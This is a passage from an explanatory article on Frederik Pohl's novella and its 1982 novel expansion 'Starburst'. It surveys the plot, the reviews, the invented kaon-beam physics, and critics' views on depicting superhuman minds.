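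mporcius compares the plan with two earlier stories in which ruthless people force others to invent things by putting them in deadly conditions. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), a biochemist named Kidder breeds a race of tiny creatures who live and think very fast. He threatens them with one disaster after another, and they survive by inventing things that he can use. In Thomas Disch's *Camp Concentration*, which first appeared in 1967, the US Army infects prisoners with a form of syphilis that makes them brilliant and kills them within months.

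Once the ship leaves, Knefhausen can control the crew only through what they believe, so he loses all control over them when they find out the mission is fake. Kidder, by contrast, can kill his creatures whenever they disobey, and the army in Disch's novel has guards and walls.

Disch's novel also resembles Pohl's story in that its characters take up a subject that sounds like nonsense to the people in charge, and end up more powerful than those people. Disch's prisoners take up alchemy, which their captors tolerate as a harmless obsession, and use it as cover for a machine that lets them take over their guards' bodies. They are hiding a plan from the start, while Pohl's crew seem to take up the *I Ching* because they like it.

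### Preaching or mockery

James Wallace Harris writes at Classics of Science Fiction that science fiction readers have always wanted to be slans, the persecuted superhumans of A. E. van Vogt's 1940 novel *Slan*. Pohl's novella gives them what they want, but Harris finds it too cynical to be aspirational. He could not decide whether Pohl was preaching or mocking, but he suspects that Pohl, like Alfred Bester, may be sneering at the feelings he arouses.

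The crew's powers are real, although a reader might think for a while that they have gone mad, given the private jokes, home-made drugs and coin-tossing in their reports. Pohl could have made the powers a delusion if he only wanted to mock the dream. Instead, Knefhausen, the most ridiculous believer in the story, is right that people can become far more than they are, but wrong to suppose that they will stay grateful. Pohl makes fun of one part of the dream, which is that fans who dreamed of being slans usually imagined that superior people would also be better people.

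## Starburst, the 1982 novel, and the later verdict on both versions

Del Rey published *Starburst* in June 1982, at about 220 pages. Pohl kept the invented planet, the crew of eight, the messages home and the decline of Washington, and he reused some of his old text almost word for word. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2023) quotes Jackman's announcement in the novella that the crew will be the "first human beings to enter upon the depths of interstellar space". The Day 40 message at Baen Books has the same phrase, but with "deeps" instead of "depths".

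The novella opens with that message, but the novel puts a whole chapter before it, with a snowy White House reception and a launch in Florida. Some of this chapter clearly dates from after 1972. The president has a farmer's permanent grin and overwhelming upper teeth, which sounds very much like Jimmy Carter. A million and a half people watch the launch from across the river from the invited guests, and some of their placards demand the Equal Rights Amendment, whose ratification deadline expired in the month the book appeared. Pohl kept the starbow, three years after physicists had shown that there would not be one. But he has Knefhausen describe it to the wife of Argentina's president while lying to her about the crew's return.

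Besides the messages and the scenes on board, the novel includes some later chapters narrated in the first person by Eve Barstow and Willis Becklund, who, as mporcius notes, change the least. Pohl also updated the physics. He tries to explain solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel, and instantons, which physicists first described in 1975.

### Eve Barstow and the unequal crew

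When we first see Eve with her husband, Jim Barstow, they are on the president's plane after the reception and she is crying. The Canadian ambassador's small daughter had been giving flowers and maple leaves to the astronauts' wives, and fell over as she reached Eve. Jim thinks Eve is frightened of the voyage. She says she is no more frightened than before, and that she is crying because the girl was so sweet. She most dreads spending the next ten years on a ship with nowhere she can be herself.

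Her loneliness turns out to have another cause: she can't learn the crew's compressed language, so she is left out of much of what they do. She is the least intelligent of the eight, though on Earth she would still be exceptional. The language helps its speakers think and work faster, and without it Eve misses the conversations in which she might have caught up. A modest difference can grow very large this way. If two people start level, and one improves by 10 per cent in each round and the other by 5, the first is four times as capable after thirty rounds.

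Eve is therefore useful to Pohl as a guide. She lives with the others and sees what they do but, like Watson with Sherlock Holmes, needs it explained to her. She can also notice what the explanations leave out, such as how her companions treat people.

Becklund is a stranger case, because he dies early in the voyage but his personality survives and goes on dealing with the crew as a "ghost". Pohl explains this many chapters later, in what mporcius calls a "vague and impressionistic fashion" that owes a good deal to Eastern mysticism. A soliton might be an apt image for a mind that keeps its pattern without its body, but the image gives no reason to think a mind could do this.

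### The children and their planet

At the reception, Knefhausen tells the Soviet ambassador that the four couples may become the ancestors of a new human race on Alpha-Aleph, so they might as well be good-looking. But he had provided the ship with birth-control devices. Silver explains that once the crew realise they can neither land nor go home, they ignore the devices and turn the *Constitution* into a generation ship, where people are born and grow up during the voyage.

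About twenty years after the launch, the crew have some fifty children, whom they have engineered to read English at two and mature at six. Most of the parents regard the children as machinery for building the planet, and Eve raises them.

The crew build their planet from asteroids and comets, and they want more material than they have. The shortage is plausible, because all the asteroids in our main belt combined would make a world only about 1,150 kilometres wide, with a twentieth of Earth's gravity, too little to hold an atmosphere. The crew also want fresh genetic material, a reasonable concern for a population with so few founders. They debate whether to get both from Earth by trade or by threats.

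The crew treat their children much as Knefhausen treated them, except that he chose adults who had volunteered for a voyage, while they design their children for a project before the children exist and can be asked. Despite their greater intelligence, the crew either don't see the resemblance or don't care.

It is less clear that the intelligence made them unkind. Eve was moved by a child before the ship left, and she and Jim had found it painful to give up the idea of a family, so her kindness may come from her character rather than her slower progress. The others may have lost theirs because of the betrayal or decades in a small ship. Becklund doesn't fit the pattern well either, because he changes less than most of the crew but later calls up a ghost of Knefhausen to humiliate him, giving the old man a big nose and making him say "oy vey". mporcius finds the joke baffling, since Pohl never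 portrayed Knefhausen as an anti-Semite.

### The kaon beam

In the novel, one of the astronauts takes revenge for the deception by using his mind to direct a stream of kaons at Earth. Kaons are real particles, but Pohl invents their effect on radioactive material, which stops being radioactive and releases tremendous heat instead. The beam ruins nuclear weapons and reactors worldwide. People lose much of their energy supply, and the heat warms the climate enough to raise the sea level.

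The attack comes during a civil war in which army units change sides and untrained boys replace the dead professionals. Kirkus Reviews describes the beam as hastening a collapse already on its way. The beam also disarms every nuclear power at once, and a Canadian leader later suggests that the world is better off than it was in the Cold War. The man who launched the attack deserves no credit for any improvement, since he acted out of rage.

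Real kaons would be useless as a weapon at this range. Even the long-lived kind lasts only about fifty billionths of a second on average. A kaon moving near the speed of light lasts longer from our point of view because its time runs slow, but to cross one light-year it would typically need about a thousand times the energy of the most energetic cosmic ray recorded.

### The Canadians say no

Eve, Becklund and six of the children travel to Earth to find out what they can get there. The ship's commander is Eve's son, who is twelve when they leave and sixteen when they arrive. Knefhausen died in prison a few months before their arrival. The president they meet governs part of a partly flooded region around Washington, where people travel on horseback, and the rest of the country has broken up into small rival territories.

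British Columbia, by contrast, is orderly and technically advanced. Its people live in efficient little apartments and carefully control their population. Their leader has come to Washington to stop the president from seizing the visitors' technology and using it to reunite the United States. She takes the visitors home with her, and they offer the technology to the Canadians. The Canadians decline because they want to keep their society as it is.

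Knefhausen took it for granted that people on Earth would want whatever the crew discovered, and worried only about how to get the discoveries made. The Canadians have good reasons to be careful. They would have to rely on machines they might never understand, from people who had already attacked the planet. Cheap new power could also upset a society that depends on a stable population and modest habits.

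But the Canadians are comfortable and lose little by refusing. The Americans on horseback have more to gain, and the Canadian leader makes sure their government doesn't get the chance. Pohl makes her position easier to accept by portraying the president as a buffoon. He also lets individuals choose differently, since some people from Earth volunteer to go with the Centaurans when they scatter to settle other parts of the galaxy.

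mporcius calls the refusal an "underwhelming" climax after 216 pages and considers it part of a familiar left-wing case against technology and trade. The novelist Jody Lynn Nye saw more in the situation in her appreciation on the blog of Pohl's publisher, Tor. She noted that Knefhausen sacrifices a few people for the needs of the many, then asked what happens "if the many decide they don't need the few". The Canadians are one answer, and it comes late enough in the book that a reader who has followed the crew's triumphs may be as surprised as the crew.

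### Reviews of the novel

Most of the field's main magazines reviewed *Starburst*. Jeff Frane reviewed it for *Locus* in March 1982, before publication, and Algis Budrys, Tom Easton and Baird Searles followed late in the year in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, *Analog* and *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*. The paperback quoted praise from newspapers, including the *Minneapolis Tribune*, which called the novel "one of the best sf novels of the past three or four years". Publishers choose the most favorable lines for a cover, so these quotes show only that some reviewers were enthusiastic.

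The Kirkus reviewer was less impressed, calling the book "non-vintage Pohl", with faceless astronauts, no strong central character and a narrative full of clichés, though Pohl's professional skill still made it "modestly workable and engaging". The novel was nominated for best science fiction novel in the 1983 *Locus* poll, as Author Wars records, but the novella had come first in its category ten years earlier.

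Silver liked the book more. He thought it was well written and up to Pohl's usual standard, though too bleak. He wondered how a country in such a state could pay for a starship, and he also wanted more about how growing up in Nazi Germany affected Knefhausen.

Later readers disagree most about whether the novel is exciting. Nye, writing around the start of 2011, praised its "irresistibly rising tension" and fascinating characters. mporcius, in 2018, found no suspense, only a flat, detached tone and an air of "bland inevitability", and judged the book "barely acceptable". Nye's piece ran with an advertisement for Pohl's next novel, so a harsh review was unlikely, but she also says she has reread *Starburst* with delight. mporcius had bought his copy hoping to like it. He suggests he was disappointed partly because the characters he follows most closely mostly watch events instead of causing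 them. Because Eve is not one of the crew's leaders, she can explain the crew to us but has little influence over what they do.

### Writing about minds cleverer than one's own

Dave Langford, a British critic and humorist, made the sharpest criticism of the expansion when he reviewed the novel for the games magazine *White Dwarf* in June 1984, soon after the British paperback came out. He thought the original worked because Pohl only hinted at how the crew became godlike. In the novel, he wrote, "the more you hear about it the less likely it sounds", and the story is "diluted to insipidity".

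Vernor Vinge ran into the same problem as a young writer in the 1960s. He had sold *Analog* a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence and proposed another about an amplified human being. John W. Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else. An author can give his superhumans science that people already know, which won't seem superhuman, or science he has made up, which a reader may be able to check. The kaon beam has the second weakness, since anyone who looks up the lifetime of a kaon can see that the beam would never arrive.

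A simple calculation also supports Langford's view. Suppose a story takes its heroes to godhood in ten steps, and a reader gives each step an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before. The chance that all ten happen is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the author writes only that the heroes changed, the reader can allow for any route, including ones that neither of them has thought of.

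People don't usually judge stories this way, though. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had been active in causes such as social justice. Most of their subjects thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the description more convincing because it fitted what they knew about her. Detail can make a novel more convincing in the same way when it fits what readers know about people. It helps much less when a man regrows a toe, because readers have never experienced anything like that.

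This may be why Silver could admire what Langford disliked. Silver praises Pohl for showing how the astronauts cope with betrayal, their own mental growth and close confinement. Pohl didn't need superhuman intelligence to write about these subjects, and adding scenes on board let him write about them at greater length. Langford was interested in how the transformation could happen, and the added length weakened the book's treatment of that.

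Readers of the novella expect gaps because they have only the crew's messages. The novel has chapters set on the ship, and gaps there start to look like ones Pohl couldn't fill. Eve partly solves this problem, since she doesn't understand everything either.

A story told from inside an amplified mind can still succeed, as Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) does. Its narrator is a man whose intelligence keeps rising. Chiang describes what the man notices and wants, and how he feels when he recognizes patterns, but gives little of his reasoning. The story is also short, so the reader has less time to want it.

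### Both versions since 2000

Most of the praise since 2000 has gone to the novella. Joachim Boaz at Science Fiction Ruminations gave it four and a half stars out of five and called it "Pohl at his best". Judging from what he had read about the novel, he doubted that the story could work as well at that length. A reader who knew both versions replied that the expansion added nothing "of real worth". James Wallace Harris, at Classics of Science Fiction, called the novella "an outstanding piece of writing" and was sorry there was no audiobook.

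The SF Encyclopedia entry on Pohl, last updated in August 2025, seems to rank the novel higher than this only because of how it gives the title. It calls the story one of "two fine tales" from Pohl's transition and lists it as *Starburst*, with the novella's title in brackets. The transition came in the early 1970s, before the 1982 novel, so the praise must be for the novella.

Baen sells the novel as an e-book and advertises it as an expansion of the "award-winning novella". According to the book site Margins, 550 Goodreads users have given it an average of 3.45 stars out of five. Almost half gave it four or five stars, and about one in seven gave it one or two, so ordinary readers have been kinder to it than Langford was. No well-known work on superintelligence appears to discuss either version.
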